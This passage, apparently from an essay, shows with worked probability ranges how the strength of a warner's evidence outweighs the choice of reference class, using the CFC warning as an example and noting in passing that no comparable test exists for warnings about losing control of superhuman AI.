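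A few dozen warnings can provide only a rough starting point of this kind. In the example of 30 warnings, the interval was 42 to 75 per cent. If the warner's argument and evidence are ten times as likely when the danger is real as when it is not, the range rises to between 88 and 97 per cent. If they are ten times as likely when the danger is not real, it falls to between 7 and 23 per cent. In either case, the quality of the argument matters far more than the choice of class. A listener who can't judge the argument still has only the original range of 42 to 75 per cent.

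Sometimes a test can show whether a warning is correct, as the balloon flights of 1975 did for part of the CFC warning. Nobody has yet found a comparable test of whether people would lose control of a superhuman AI, so the choice of reference class still strongly influences that debate.
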